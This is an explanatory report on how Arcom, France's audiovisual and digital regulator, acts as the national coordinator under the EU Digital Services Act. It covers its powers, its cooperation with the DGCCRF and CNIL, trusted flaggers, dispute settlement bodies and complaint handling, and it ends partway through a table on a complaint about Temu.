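# Arcom as France's coordinator for the EU Digital Services Act

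## How the 2024 law gave Arcom the role, and what powers came with it

Arcom, the Autorité de régulation de la communication audiovisuelle et numérique, is France's independent regulator of broadcasting and online communication. France created it on 1 January 2022 by merging its broadcasting regulator, the CSA, with Hadopi, a smaller authority that worked against online piracy. Its board has nine members, who each serve a single six-year term. The President of the Republic appoints the chair, and the heads of the two houses of parliament and of the two highest courts appoint the rest.

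*Rapport d'information* (Szczurek, 2025), a review of Arcom for the Senate's finance committee, counted 16 laws, ordinances and EU regulations that had added to the authority's work in recent years. One of them, the SREN law of 21 May 2024, made Arcom France's digital services coordinator. The role comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA, or RSN in French texts), the 2022 EU regulation that sets duties for companies that carry, store or spread other people's content online. Each member state must name one coordinator to organise enforcement at home and represent the country in dealings with the other coordinators and the European Commission.

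### The DSA's tiers

The DSA covers "intermediary services" and imposes more duties on services that are closer to the public. Companies that only transmit data or keep temporary copies of it, such as internet access providers and content delivery networks, have the fewest duties. They must publish a contact point, explain in their terms of use how they restrict content, cooperate with the authorities and report once a year on their moderation. Hosting services, which store content for their customers, must also let anyone report a specific item as illegal.

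Online platforms, such as social networks and dating apps, are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. They must have an internal complaints channel, handle notices from trusted flaggers first, and protect minors who use them. Marketplaces where consumers buy from professional sellers must also check who those sellers are. The top tier covers services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. These very large services must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning society-wide harms such as damage to elections or public health.

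A company with fewer than 50 staff and less than 10 million euros in turnover or total assets does not have to publish a transparency report and is exempt from most of the platform duties, as Arcom (2025) explains in its first yearly analysis of French providers' reports. Classifying a service can still be complicated. For example, the discussion forum of jeuxvideo.com counts as an online platform even though the rest of the site publishes its own articles.

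A member state may divide supervision of the DSA among several authorities, as France does, but Article 49 requires it to have a single coordinator. Without one, a regulator in Dublin with a question about a French marketplace would first have to work out which French authority handles which article.

### A designation three months late

Member states had until 17 February 2024 to name their coordinators. The DSA began to apply to intermediaries in general that day; it had applied to the very large services since 25 August 2023, according to Arcom's *Nouvelle étape décisive pour le règlement européen sur les services numériques (RSN)* (2024).

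France missed the deadline for designating its coordinator by about three months. The government presented its bill in May 2023, and both houses of parliament passed versions that year but did not agree on a common text until March 2024. The National Assembly gave the final vote on 10 April, and the Constitutional Council struck out part of the text on 17 May, according to the chronology in Vie publique's *Loi du 21 mai 2024*. The law appeared in the official journal on 22 May. Arcom (2024) welcomed it that day for making the designation official.

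Article 51 of the SREN law gave Arcom the role by adding a new Article 7 to France's 2004 law on confidence in the digital economy (LCEN). Article 7 gives Arcom two roles. As a "competent authority", it supervises providers and can punish them. As coordinator, it represents France on the European Board for Digital Services, the group of national coordinators that the Commission chairs, and coordinates the other French authorities.

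### Who supervises whom

The authorities of the member state where a provider has its main establishment, roughly its head office, supervise its activity across the whole Union. Arcom therefore supervises the classified-ads site Leboncoin even when the user concerned is Belgian. If a social network has its European seat in Dublin, the Irish coordinator supervises it, however many French users it has, and Arcom can only pass on evidence and ask for action.

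A company with no base in the EU must appoint a legal representative in a member state, and the representative's address determines which state supervises the company. If it appoints nobody, any member state may act against it, including France. Finding the representative can take considerable work. In Szczurek's view, the death of the French streamer Jean Pormanove during a live broadcast on the Australian platform Kick in August 2025 showed how hard it is to regulate platforms based abroad. Arcom planned to propose a standard European method for exchanging information and finding these representatives faster.

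The Commission alone supervises the extra duties on systemic risk that apply to very large services. By November 2025 it had designated 25 such services, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X, and none of the 25 had its main establishment in France. Arcom therefore does not directly supervise the platforms most people associate with internet regulation.

Arcom has identified about 220 providers that probably have their main establishment in France and fall under the DSA, and it expects the true number to be several hundred. They include the telecoms company Orange, the web host OVHcloud, the car-sharing service BlaBlaCar and Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets.

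### The split between Arcom, DGCCRF and CNIL

Arcom shares supervision of these French providers with two older bodies, the economy ministry's consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF) and the data protection authority (CNIL).

| Authority | Duties it enforces | DSA articles |
|---|---|---|
| Arcom | Most duties of intermediaries, hosts and platforms | 9 to 28, except Article 18 and the parts below |
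| DGCCRF | On marketplaces: deceptive design, checks on sellers' identity, information for buyers | 25 (marketplaces only), 30, 31, 32 |
| CNIL | Explaining to users why they see an advertisement; bans on advertising that profiles minors or relies on sensitive data | 26(1)(d), 26(3), 28(2) |

Article 18, the other exception in Arcom's row, requires hosts to alert the police or the courts when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

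On 27 June 2024, the three bodies signed an agreement on how they would work together, Arcom's *Convention encadrant la coopération pour la mise en œuvre du règlement* (2024). Arcom's role as coordinator does not place it above the other two. Each body must systematically tell the others about facts that fall within those bodies' fields, where possible through Agora, the Commission's information-sharing system for the DSA. One authority's staff may join another's investigation if the authority that opened it agrees. Technical teams meet at least every three months and the leadership at least once a year.

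Complaints follow the same division. Suppose a user complains to Arcom that a marketplace hides its sellers' identities and also shows teenagers advertising based on profiling. Arcom must send the first point to the DGCCRF and the second to the CNIL, and the user learns where each has gone. If the complaint reaches the CNIL first, the CNIL sends Arcom a copy. On the day of signature, Arcom (2024) said it could also consult both partners about organisations applying to become trusted flaggers.

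It is harder to judge how well this works in practice. Szczurek found that cooperation between the authorities ran smoothly, but recommended that they pool more of their expertise.

### From a letter to a fine

The SREN law gave Arcom the powers that Articles 51 and 52 of the DSA require every coordinator to have over the providers it supervises. These powers run roughly in order of severity.

Arcom can demand information from the provider or from others who may know about a suspected breach, such as an auditor. It can inspect business premises or ask a judge to order an inspection, and it can copy documents and data and question staff. If the provider offers to change its practices, Arcom can accept the offer as a binding commitment, which may close the case without a finding of fault.

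Arcom can issue a formal notice (*mise en demeure*), an order to comply by a set date. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For wrong, incomplete or missing information, or for refusing an inspection, the maximum fine is 1%. Arcom can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover until the provider complies.

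A French platform with a worldwide turnover of 50 million euros could be fined up to 3 million euros for breaching its duties and up to 500,000 euros for giving misleading answers. Its average daily turnover is about 137,000 euros, so the daily penalty could reach about 6,850 euros, or a little over 205,000 euros for a month of delay. The actual sum must be proportionate to the gravity and length of the breach and to the company's means.

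Under the DSA, the coordinator needs a court order to cut off access to a service. It can request one only after its other powers have failed, and only for a continuing breach that causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening people's life or safety. The order initially lasts four weeks.

### Forty-nine transparency reports

Arcom has so far used its supervisory role most systematically, and without coercion, to analyse the transparency reports that French providers publish. French law requires it to send parliament this analysis every year. Its board adopted the first one, which covers 49 providers and mostly the year 2024, on 17 December 2025.

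Providers must publish these reports but don't have to send them to the regulator. Arcom's staff therefore searched for them and added those that companies sent in. As a result, the sample favours firms that took the duty seriously. Arcom also named services whose reports it could not find, including the film site AlloCiné, the health forum Doctissimo and the search engine Qwant. Comparing 49 with the 220 known providers would overstate the shortfall, because the smallest firms don't have to publish a report.

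The reports were uneven. Sixteen providers gave no usable description of how they moderate, and Arcom found Leboncoin's 815-page PDF particularly hard to use. Only five providers gave figures for the accuracy or error rate of their automated moderation. This is probably the most serious gap, given how much some services rely on automation. Software alone made 86% of moderation decisions at the property site Se Loger, 72% at the electronics retailer Darty and around half, nearly 4 million, at the dating service Meetic.

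The number of notices varied so widely that Arcom doubted whether illegal content alone could explain it. The dating app happn counted just over a million, while Darty counted 90. A low figure may mean that a service has little illegal content or that users cannot find the button to report it, and it is impossible to tell which from the reports. Nearly half the providers mentioned no orders from public authorities. The retailer E.Leclerc reported a median of 109 days for acting on two orders to remove content, which Arcom thought odd but would not judge without knowing the cases.

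Arcom responded mildly. It expressed regret and surprise, alerted some companies to technical faults, and hoped that the Commission's standard template, compulsory since 1 July 2025, would improve matters. It describes its approach to the DSA's first phase as cooperative, with workshops and meetings for the companies it supervises. That seems reasonable for a first exercise, but it means we can learn little from the analysis about how Arcom treats a provider that resists.

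### The Mym investigation

In October 2026, Arcom opened an investigation into Mym, a French platform where creators sell access to exclusive and often sexual content. Arcom suspects Mym of failing in its duties on transparency and the protection of minors, according to 20 Minutes' *L'Arcom ouvre une enquête sur la plateforme française Mym* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *L'ARCOM exige des réponses au « OnlyFans français »* that the suspected breaches fall under the DSA and concern age checks in particular. It was the first such case against a French social network, according to Jonniaux (2026) in *MYM dans le viseur de l'Arcom*.

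Mym was already among the 49 providers in the 2025 analysis, where it declared 3,405 notices and 12 external moderators. Arcom listed it under both social networks and marketplaces because its creators sell to consumers. The DGCCRF could therefore have a say on some of its duties, while Arcom is responsible for protecting minors.

The headline of Jonniaux's article suggested that Mym could be banned within 15 days. That seems inconsistent with the DSA, which allows a block only if a court orders it and milder measures have failed. The 15 days seem more likely to be Mym's deadline to reply. The latest reports, from 20 October 2026, describe an open investigation with no finding against the company.

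### Arcom's national tasks, and where EU law stops them

Much of Arcom's work falls outside its role as coordinator. It allots broadcasting frequencies, monitors political balance on television and radio, enforces the rules on financing French film, and has pirate sites blocked (nearly 8,000 by late 2025). The 112,854 complaints it received in 2024 were about broadcast programmes and were not made under the DSA.

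Age checks on pornographic sites are also a national task, though EU law limits it. Under a French law of 2020, the regulator had to send a site a formal notice, wait 15 days and then ask a Paris court to order it blocked. Under the SREN law, Arcom now sets the technical standard for age checks, can fine sites that fall short of it, and can itself order internet providers to block them and search engines to delist them.

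This works most simply against sites based in France or outside the EU. If a site is based in another member state, the EU's 2000 e-commerce directive lets France act only against a specific service, for a reason such as protecting minors, and normally only after asking the home state to act and notifying the Commission. The SREN law therefore applies to such sites only once French ministers have named them in an order. Some of the biggest sites, including Pornhub and XVideos, are also very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, so the Commission oversees their systemic risks.

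According to Satellifacts' *Arcom : 31 sites pornographiques dans le viseur du régulateur* (2026), the action Arcom announced on 29 July 2026 used both SREN and DSA tools against 31 more pornographic sites and was the regulator's largest operation to date. Boero's *Sites pornographiques* (2026) put the new total at 66 sites. Musset's *Nouvelle offensive contre les sites porno* (2026) reported that, alongside blocking and delisting, Arcom began proceedings at both French and European level.

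France was less successful with social networks. The DSA is a "maximum harmonisation" measure, which means member states may not add their own requirements in the fields it covers. A French minimum age with duties for platforms was bound to run into this limit, since the networks teenagers use most have their European bases in other countries. When the deputy Laure Miller proposed such a law, the Commission responded with a detailed opinion, its formal objection to a draft national rule. In July, FW.MEDIA's *Protection des mineurs* (2026) described the opinion as a correction of the French approach that left the wider campaign intact.

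In August the Constitutional Council struck down the ban on social networks for under-15s. Wery (2026) explains in *Interdiction d’accès aux réseaux sociaux pour les mineurs* that the Council accepted the principle of a ban but faulted the method. The Council tests laws against the French constitution, so this was a separate hurdle from the Commission's. By September President Macron was asking for a ban at European level (FW.MEDIA, *Mineurs et réseaux sociaux*, 2026), which is where the power to bind TikTok or Instagram lies.

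### Money and staff

Arcom had 49.9 million euros in the 2025 budget for all its missions, and a ceiling of 379 full-time equivalent posts. Actual staffing in 2025 was about 363, up from 345 in 2022. The DSA's share is hard to isolate because none of the five headings in Arcom's budget corresponds to platform regulation.

Senator Szczurek warned in October 2025 that steadily adding tasks could spread Arcom too thin unless parliament set clear priorities. Szczurek wanted to put digital regulation and the fight against sports piracy first. Staff representatives described heavy workloads, high turnover among younger employees and trouble recruiting digital specialists, whom private firms and other regulators also want.

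Arcom made a similar point in its answers to the Senate, noting that its staff ceiling had risen by 28 posts since 2022, while Germany gave its own regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, 70 posts for the DSA alone. The comparison is rough but, if anything, understates the gap, because Arcom's extra posts also had to cover other new tasks. Arcom's president, Martin Ajdari, called the coordinator role an "immense operational challenge" in the regulator's annual report. Parliament cut the state grant, which supplies 99% of Arcom's cash income, by 1 million euros in 2025. In August of that year, Arcom learned that its planned grants for 2026 to 2028 would be about 2 million euros a year lower than it had expected.

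## How Arcom selects and supervises trusted flaggers

A trusted flagger is an organisation that reports illegal content and whose reports online platforms must handle first. Article 22 of the DSA created the status, and each country's coordinator awards it to organisations established there. This is one of the few decisions Arcom can take alone that apply across the EU. Even TikTok and Instagram, which Arcom does not supervise, must prioritise reports from a flagger it has approved.

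Before the DSA, some platforms already favoured reports from specialist organisations, on terms that varied by company. Point de Contact, an association that has worked against illegal content online for more than 25 years, describes these arrangements from experience in its *Rapport de Transparence 2025*. The DSA added a common duty for platforms and a public procedure for choosing flaggers. Private arrangements remain legal, and some organisations still use them alongside the DSA system.

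### The application

Arcom opened applications for trusted flagger status on 27 June 2024 and set no closing date. Companies, charities, trade unions and public bodies can apply if they are established in France, but individuals cannot. Arcom's *Guide de candidature au statut de signaleur de confiance* explains how the regulator interprets the three conditions in Article 22.

An applicant must have expertise in finding and reporting a given type of illegal content, including knowledge of the relevant French and EU law. It must be independent of platforms, so no platform may supervise its flagging or supply most of its budget. It must also work diligently, accurately and objectively. Arcom takes this to mean that it submits good-quality notices, has enough staff and money, and shows a clear commitment to users' safety and rights.

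The independence condition allows some funding from platforms. Meta, Google, TikTok and X were all members of Point de Contact in 2025, and platforms supplied 12% of its budget. None of them sat on its board, and in 2026 the association changed its statutes to keep them off. X ended its membership that year.

Arcom's application form, the *Acte de candidature au statut de signaleur de confiance*, lists 15 families of illegal content, including child abuse material, hate speech, fraud, counterfeit goods and the sale of protected animals. Arcom and its European counterparts agreed on common categories so that flaggers in different countries could work in the same fields. Applicants choose their fields and name the countries whose law they plan to use. A French association that wants to report content as illegal under German law must show that it knows the language and the legal system.

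Arcom also requires applicants to state how many notices they sent to platforms in the previous year, how many the platforms rejected, and why. They must name their board members and any ties those members have to platforms, break down their funding by source, and explain how they correct mistakes. A new organisation can apply without a track record, and Arcom then looks at the experience of the people who will do the flagging.

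Arcom may interview applicants, use press articles and consult the CNIL, the DGCCRF or the platforms, provided the applicant can respond. It has two months to decide once the file is complete. The status lasts three years and covers only the fields and countries named in Arcom's decision. After granting the status, Arcom sends the flagger's details to the Commission, which keeps a public EU-wide list.

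### La Team Moore's failed appeal

On 11 December 2024, Arcom refused trusted flagger status to La Team Moore, an association that tries to expose paedophiles online. Its members create profiles of fictional children, gather evidence against the adults who approach them and hand it to the courts. The association asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the refusal, citing its experience in fighting sexual offences against minors online.

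The Conseil d'État (2025) rejected the request on 17 October 2025, in case no. 501359. It found nothing in the file to show that La Team Moore had particular expertise in reporting illegal content, especially child abuse material, to hosts and platforms. The association had no significant experience of that work and had not shown that its members had the necessary skills. The court therefore concluded that Arcom had applied Article 22 correctly. Its reasoning relied only on the expertise condition, and the judgment does not separately set out Arcom's own grounds.

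The ruling gives "expertise" a fairly narrow meaning. A flagger must identify a specific item, explain why it is illegal and get that explanation to the right company, so knowing a type of crime well is not enough. Catching suspects requires different skills. Point de Contact, which did obtain the status, is the only French recipient of reports from INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for child abuse material, and received about 49,000 of them in 2025.

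### The nine flaggers

Arcom had approved nine organisations as trusted flaggers by 28 May 2026. Its *Implementing the European regulation on digital services (RSN/DSA)* (2026) announced the ninth that day and listed all nine. Its *Implementation of the European regulation on digital services (RSN/DSA)* (2025) had named four of them together in March 2025.

| Organisation | Approved or announced | Field or main activity |
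|---|---|---|
| e-Enfance | November 2024 | Protection of children online |
| ALPA | 27 March 2025 | Film and television piracy |
| IFAW | 27 March 2025 | Illegal trade in wild animals |
| INDECOSA-CGT | 27 March 2025 | Consumer protection |
| Point de Contact | 27 March 2025 | Child protection, sexual violence, illegal speech, attacks on dignity, identity abuse |
| Addictions France | 2 April 2025 | Illegal advertising for alcohol and gambling |
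| Crif | Probably between April and July 2025, from its place in Arcom's list | Antisemitism |
| Licra | July 2025 | Racist and antisemitic speech, praise of terrorism |
| CNCT | 28 May 2026 | Illegal promotion of tobacco, vaping and nicotine products |

Crif represents France's Jewish institutions, Licra is an anti-racist association founded in 1927, and the CNCT (2026) campaigns against smoking. There seems to be no press coverage since May 2026 of a tenth flagger or a withdrawal.

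The DSA's preamble calls for a limited number of trusted flaggers, since priority loses its value when too many organisations have it. Arcom has set no quota, but it encourages trade federations to apply on behalf of their members. In May 2026 it was still inviting organisations in every field to apply. Arcom has approved nine flaggers in just under two years, so France seems far from having too many.

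### From notice to decision

When Addictions France finds, for example, an Instagram post in which an influencer promotes a whisky without the health warning that French law requires, it usually writes to the influencer first. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), 58% of the 450 people it has approached since 2022 took their posts down or stopped publishing such content.

If the post stays up, Addictions France can send Instagram a notice. The notice must explain why the post is illegal, give its exact URL, identify the sender and include a statement of good faith. Instagram must acknowledge the notice, handle it before notices from ordinary users and decide without undue delay, though the DSA sets no specific deadline.

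Instagram then decides for itself whether the post is illegal. If it agrees that it is, it must remove the post or block access to it. Otherwise, the post can stay up. In either case, Instagram must tell Addictions France what it has decided and how to contest the decision. If it restricts the post, it must also give the influencer clear and specific reasons, and the influencer can appeal.

Arcom put the platform's duty more strongly in its March 2025 announcement, saying that a platform must remove the content promptly unless it disputes that the content is manifestly illegal. The application guide is clearer that platforms make the moderation decisions and remain responsible for them, even when the notice comes from a trusted flagger.

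Hosts still face legal pressure to remove content, because they can become liable for a user's post if they know it is illegal and do not act promptly. Under Article 16, a notice gives a host that knowledge if a diligent company could tell that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. This rule applies to notices from anyone. A trusted flagger's notice may be better argued, but the flagger's status does not make it legally binding.

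A platform can refuse to act even when a specialist thinks the law is obvious, as Meta's response to Addictions France shows. The association had reported 14 posts promoting alcohol to Meta outside the trusted flagger procedure. Meta's lawyers replied that the company could not determine whether the posts were manifestly illegal and that the posts did not break its rules. Addictions France objected that about a third of them lacked the compulsory health warning, which anyone could check by looking. That objection seems strong for those posts.

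The priority rule covers online platforms but not internet access providers or companies that only host websites, and it exempts platforms run by small firms. Even large platforms have been slow to set up access for flaggers. Addictions France had contact with 11 services but got a working dedicated channel at only six. Amazon never replied, and LinkedIn rejected its registration because the account name, "loi evin" (after the French law on alcohol advertising), was not a first name and surname.

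Arcom cannot solve such problems directly, because LinkedIn and Amazon have their European headquarters in Ireland and Luxembourg. In March, Point de Contact (2026) reserved the right to file formal complaints against services that had failed to meet their obligations.

### Supervision after approval

Arcom has more control over the flaggers themselves. Each must publish a report at least once a year and send it to Arcom. The report must give the number of notices, broken down by the company notified, the type of content and the action taken, and explain how the flagger protects its independence.

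If a platform has evidence that a trusted flagger has sent many vague, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must pass that evidence to Arcom. If Arcom finds legitimate grounds for an investigation, it suspends the flagger's status until the investigation ends. Arcom can also investigate on its own initiative or in response to information from others. If the flagger no longer meets the three conditions, Arcom must withdraw its status, after giving it a chance to respond.

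A flagger that wants a second term must apply again. Arcom then checks whether the flagger's situation has changed, whether it has published its reports and whether it has sent many poor notices. The first approvals date from November 2024, so no French flagger has yet reached this stage.

Trusted flagger status brings no funding, and for now lack of money may be a bigger threat to the system than bad notices. Reports to Point de Contact rose by 186% in 2025 to 122,317, and its four lawyers processed only 79,691 of them. The association wants an EU fund for flaggers, which could draw on fines under the DSA. Addictions France has the right to flag gambling advertising but suspended that work when its project funding ended. The funding for its work on alcohol runs out in December 2027.

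According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026), broadcasters and producers have promised to report clearly illegal messages through Arcom's trusted flaggers when contestants on entertainment shows face online abuse.

### What the flaggers' figures show

Point de Contact's *Rapport d'activités 2025* (2026) presents the association as France's leading trusted flagger, with 29,640 notices and a 97% removal rate. Of those notices, 26,543 went to the web host OVHcloud, almost all for child abuse images on a single image-hosting site that criminal networks were exploiting. Without OVHcloud, the removal rate falls to 73%.

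OVHcloud is also a host rather than an online platform in this context, so the priority rule did not apply to those notices. Only 715 of the 29,640 notices went to online platforms, which removed 459 items, or 64%. The success behind the 97% is real and valuable, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of trusted flagger status.

| Flagger and period | Recipients | Notified | Removed or blocked |
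|---|---|---|---|
| Point de Contact, 2025 | All services | 29,640 | 97% |
| | All except OVHcloud | 3,097 | 73% |
| | Very large platforms | 571 | 58% |
| | Other online platforms | 144 | 88% |
| Addictions France, April to December 2025 | Six platforms | 93 | 27% |
| Licra, October 2025 to February 2026 | X | 340 | 89% |
| | Meta's platforms | 69 | 78% |

Results also vary by type of content. Services removed 99.88% of the child abuse and other child protection items that Point de Contact reported. For sexual violence, a category that mostly concerns adults, the rate was 64%, with 555 of 1,532 items still online. This category includes intimate images shared without consent, which the association considers the main problem, but also sexual blackmail and harassment. For illegal speech, only about half of 400 items came down. (Point de Contact's press release gives 239 of 571 speech items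 still online, but in the full report those figures cover every type of content on very large platforms.)

The flaggers collect these figures themselves. They choose what to report, decide that it is illegal and check whether it has gone. The figures therefore do not prove that removed content was illegal or that platforms were wrong when they refused to remove something. It may also be unclear who removed an item. Of the OVHcloud items, 26,523 disappeared without a formal reply to Point de Contact, so the website's operator or the person who uploaded them could have taken some down.

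The reports also don't compare trusted flaggers' notices with similar notices from ordinary users, which we would need to measure the effect of priority. Arcom said in its guide that it would provide a format for the reports later. The first reports are hard to compare because they cover different periods and Point de Contact's totals appear to include nearly three months before its approval.

Licra's *Rapport annuel signaleur de confiance* (2026) gives a removal rate of 89% for X, while X removed about 60% of the hate speech that Point de Contact reported. X may have improved during 2025, or Licra may have picked clearer cases. Different definitions of removal probably do not explain the gap, since both associations count posts as removed if they are blocked in France but visible elsewhere. Most of the posts that X acted on after Licra reported them remained available outside the EU.

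Flaggers can measure response times more reliably, because they see when a reply arrives. X answered 97% of Licra's notices, nearly always within 24 hours, while Discord took about a week or longer. Addictions France waited about 12 days on average, which is too slow for Instagram stories, which disappear after one day.

Addictions France's older reporting methods also seem to have worked better than its trusted flagger status. TikTok has removed or blocked more than 93% of the 514 items the association has sent through a private channel since 2022, but it refused the only notice the association sent as a trusted flagger. Meta acted on 76% of items reported by registered letter. The association made only 34 reports under its new status, covering 93 items, so the results are weak evidence that the status makes platforms less responsive, but better evidence that it does not guarantee their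 cooperation.

### The censorship objection

Critics of trusted flaggers mainly object that the state gives campaigning groups a privileged say over other people's speech, and that platforms will remove lawful posts to avoid trouble. This objection is part of a wider unease about Arcom's role. Szczepanski (2026), in *“Disinformation,” “hate,” “systemic risks”*, describes how Arcom went from regulating broadcasting frequencies to supervising platforms and discourse, as the political consensus behind that change weakens.

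The objection is partly sound. Most of the nine French flaggers campaign for a cause, and some go to court for it. Addictions France counts 126 concluded cases since 1991 that led to penalties over alcohol advertising. Article 22 requires flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of governments, and the EU and the French state together provide roughly half of Point de Contact's income. When Arcom approved the CNCT, it noted that the choice matched its strategic priority of fighting public health risks on platforms, so a regulator with different priorities might encourage different flaggers.

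Platforms also have more reason to remove a post than to keep it, because leaving up an illegal post after a clear notice risks liability, while wrongly removing a lawful one usually has few consequences for them. Flaggers can also ask platforms to do more than the law requires. In exceptional cases, as a last resort for victims, Point de Contact asks a platform to apply its own rules to content that seems lawful but harms someone. Licra wants platforms to delete posts that break their rules worldwide, instead of blocking them only in the EU.

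The DSA sets safeguards for the trusted flagger system. The status covers illegal content, as defined by EU or national law, and a flagger's notices get priority only in its approved fields. Platforms must decide on notices objectively and not arbitrarily, and must give reasons to users whose posts they restrict. Flaggers must publish their results and can lose their status for poor work. Organisations without a campaigning purpose can also become flaggers, and the preamble mentions police units and Europol as examples.

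Platforms often leave up content that French trusted flaggers report. X left up about half of the items that Point de Contact reported, including all 57 that Point de Contact had classed as manipulation of information. Platforms refused 24 of Addictions France's 34 reports. Some flaggers also screen the reports they receive. Licra did not pass on 215 of the 330 reports submitted through its public form, some because they described no offence and others because the content was already gone. A second, senior lawyer checks each notice before Licra sends it.

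These refusals make automatic removal unlikely, but they do not rule out that some posts were removed by mistake. X acted quickly on a high share of Licra's notices, which could reflect careful flagging or hasty moderation. An independent review of a sample of removed posts would help settle the question, as would figures on how often platforms restore flagged posts after an appeal. Article 22 does not require flaggers to publish such reviews or figures.

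## Where users can contest a platform's decision or complain about a platform

Users who think a platform was wrong to remove a post, or to leave one up, can ask an independent dispute settlement body to review the decision under Article 21 of the DSA. The review may lead the platform to restore a removed post. Users who think the platform is breaking the DSA, for example by hiding the button for reporting illegal content, can complain to Arcom under Article 53. The complaint may lead to an investigation and a fine, but Arcom does not rule on whether a particular post should stay online.

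### Certifying a dispute settlement body

An organisation that wants to review such disputes applies to the coordinator of the country where it is established, which in France is Arcom. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* sets out what the applicant must show.

A body seeking certification to settle disputes out of court must be independent of platforms and their users, including financially. Article 21 also requires independence from people and organisations that report content, so a trusted flagger such as Licra would struggle to qualify. The body needs expertise in at least one area of illegal content or in the rules of at least one type of platform. Its members' pay must not depend on who wins a dispute.

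The body must also let users file cases and send documents online. It must work quickly and cheaply in at least one official EU language, and follow clear and fair rules of procedure that it publishes. The coordinator's certificate states which subjects and languages the body can handle.

A certificate lasts up to five years and is renewable. Each year, a certified body must tell its coordinator how many disputes it received, how they ended, how long they took on average and any difficulties it had. Every two years, the coordinator reports on all the bodies it has certified. If an investigation shows that a body no longer meets the conditions, the coordinator must withdraw the certificate, after giving the body a chance to respond.

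Platforms pay most of the fees, which could make a body lenient towards them. But users choose the body, so one that often sides with users may attract more cases and earn more. The DSA limits this second incentive by capping the fees charged to platforms at the body's costs. The rule on members' pay helps limit both incentives, but even with both safeguards, a body still needs enough cases to survive.

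### One dispute from start to finish

If Instagram removes a French photographer's picture for breaking its nudity rules, she has at least six months to complain through its free internal system. Instagram may not use software alone to decide her complaint.

An Instagram user can also take a dispute straight to a certified dispute-settlement body or to a court. The user can choose any certified body that covers Instagram and works in a language they can use. The body usually charges users little or nothing, and it must publish its fees in advance. Instagram must engage with the body in good faith, but it may refuse if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved.

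The body must decide within 90 days of receiving the complaint, or within 180 if the case is very complex. If it sides with the photographer, Instagram pays all the body's fees and refunds her reasonable expenses. If it sides with Instagram, she does not have to cover the company's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

Instagram can still refuse to restore the picture, because the decision does not bind either side. The photographer can then sue, and the body's reasoning may help her, but the court will decide for itself. A platform may take part in the procedure and reject the result, but refusing to engage in good faith breaches the DSA and would be grounds for an Article 53 complaint.

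Platforms must publish the share of disputes in which they carried out the decision of the out-of-court dispute settlement body. Article 21 does not require these bodies to include that figure in their annual reports, so the main evidence on compliance comes from the platforms themselves.

People who report content have the same right to a review as people who post it. For example, if a platform rejects a notice from Addictions France about an alcohol advertisement, the association can take the decision to a dispute settlement body. It would need one that can judge cases under French advertising law, which narrows the choice.

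### No French body so far

In late April 2026, the European Commission listed nine certified bodies in eight countries, none of them certified by Arcom. French users can still get a review from one of them because a certificate is valid throughout the EU. Five of the nine work in French.

| Body | Certified in | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADROIT | Malta | July 2024 | Marketplaces, booking, crowdfunding, gaming and content-sharing platforms |
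| User Rights | Germany | August 2024 | Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn and Pinterest; in French, only breaches of platform rules |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Ireland | September 2024 | Breaches of content rules on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads |
| ADR Center | Italy | December 2024 | Many types of dispute, including hate speech, fraud, privacy and disinformation |
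| ADR Point | Greece | June 2025 | Many types of dispute, including illegal speech, fraud, privacy and intellectual property |

The photographer could choose User Rights or Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts content in any language spoken in the EU and offers its guidance, forms and decisions in French. A seller in dispute with Leboncoin might take the case to ADROIT, a body certified in Malta, which could then review a French company's decision about a French user.

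The list offers fewer options for disputes that depend on French law. Appeals Centre Europe describes its field as platforms' content policies, and User Rights limits its French-language work to platform rules. ADR Center and ADR Point do cover illegal content in French, but each works in more than a dozen languages, and the list gives no information about how much French law they know. X users also have fewer obvious choices, because neither Appeals Centre Europe nor User Rights lists that platform.

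A French body with expertise in an area such as hate speech or alcohol advertising could fill this gap. It would have to compete with established bodies for cases, which may help explain why none has appeared. The DSA also lets member states set up a body themselves. Austria's certified body is a division of RTR, the company that supports the country's media regulator.

France has no certified dispute settlement body, so Arcom has no certificate to revoke. If French users find that Appeals Centre Europe is slow or biased, Arcom can pass the evidence to the Irish coordinator, the only authority that can revoke the centre's certificate.

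### A complaint's path through Arcom

Any user in France can complain to Arcom that an online intermediary is breaking the DSA. A non-profit association can complain on behalf of users who have given it a mandate, if its purposes include a legitimate interest in seeing the DSA respected. Because the complaint must allege a breach of the regulation, objecting that TikTok left up a particular video is weak. Objecting that TikTok never answers notices about illegal videos is stronger, because that could breach Article 16.

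Arcom then determines which authority should handle the complaint. If the provider is French, Arcom keeps the complaint or passes it to the DGCCRF or the CNIL. If the provider has its main establishment elsewhere in the EU, Arcom assesses the complaint and, where appropriate, sends it to that country's coordinator, and may add its opinion. For most large social networks, that coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

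Both the complainant and the provider have the right to be heard and to learn how the complaint is progressing, under rules set by national law. But Article 53 sets no deadline for a decision and does not oblige the receiving coordinator to open an investigation. Arcom can also formally ask the other coordinator to examine a suspected breach. That coordinator must then reply within two months and explain what it has done or plans to do.

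A complaint does not bring compensation either. Users who have lost money because a provider broke the DSA have to claim it in court.

### UFC-Que Choisir's complaint about Temu

The consumer association UFC-Que Choisir complained to Arcom about the shopping platform Temu on 16 May 2024, six days before Arcom officially became France's coordinator. The complaint alleged manipulative practices and a lack of information about sellers and about how Temu recommends products.

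Temu has its European base in Dublin, so the Irish authorities have jurisdiction over its duties as a marketplace. Ireland has also divided the work, and its Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) enforces the articles specific to marketplaces (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025, activity report for 2024).

| Allegation | Competent authority if Temu were French | Competent authority in Ireland |
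|---|---|---|
| Manipulative design | DGCCRF | Coimisiún na Meán |
| Too little information about sellers | DGCCRF | CCPC |
| Opaque recommendations | Arcom | Coimisiún na Meán |

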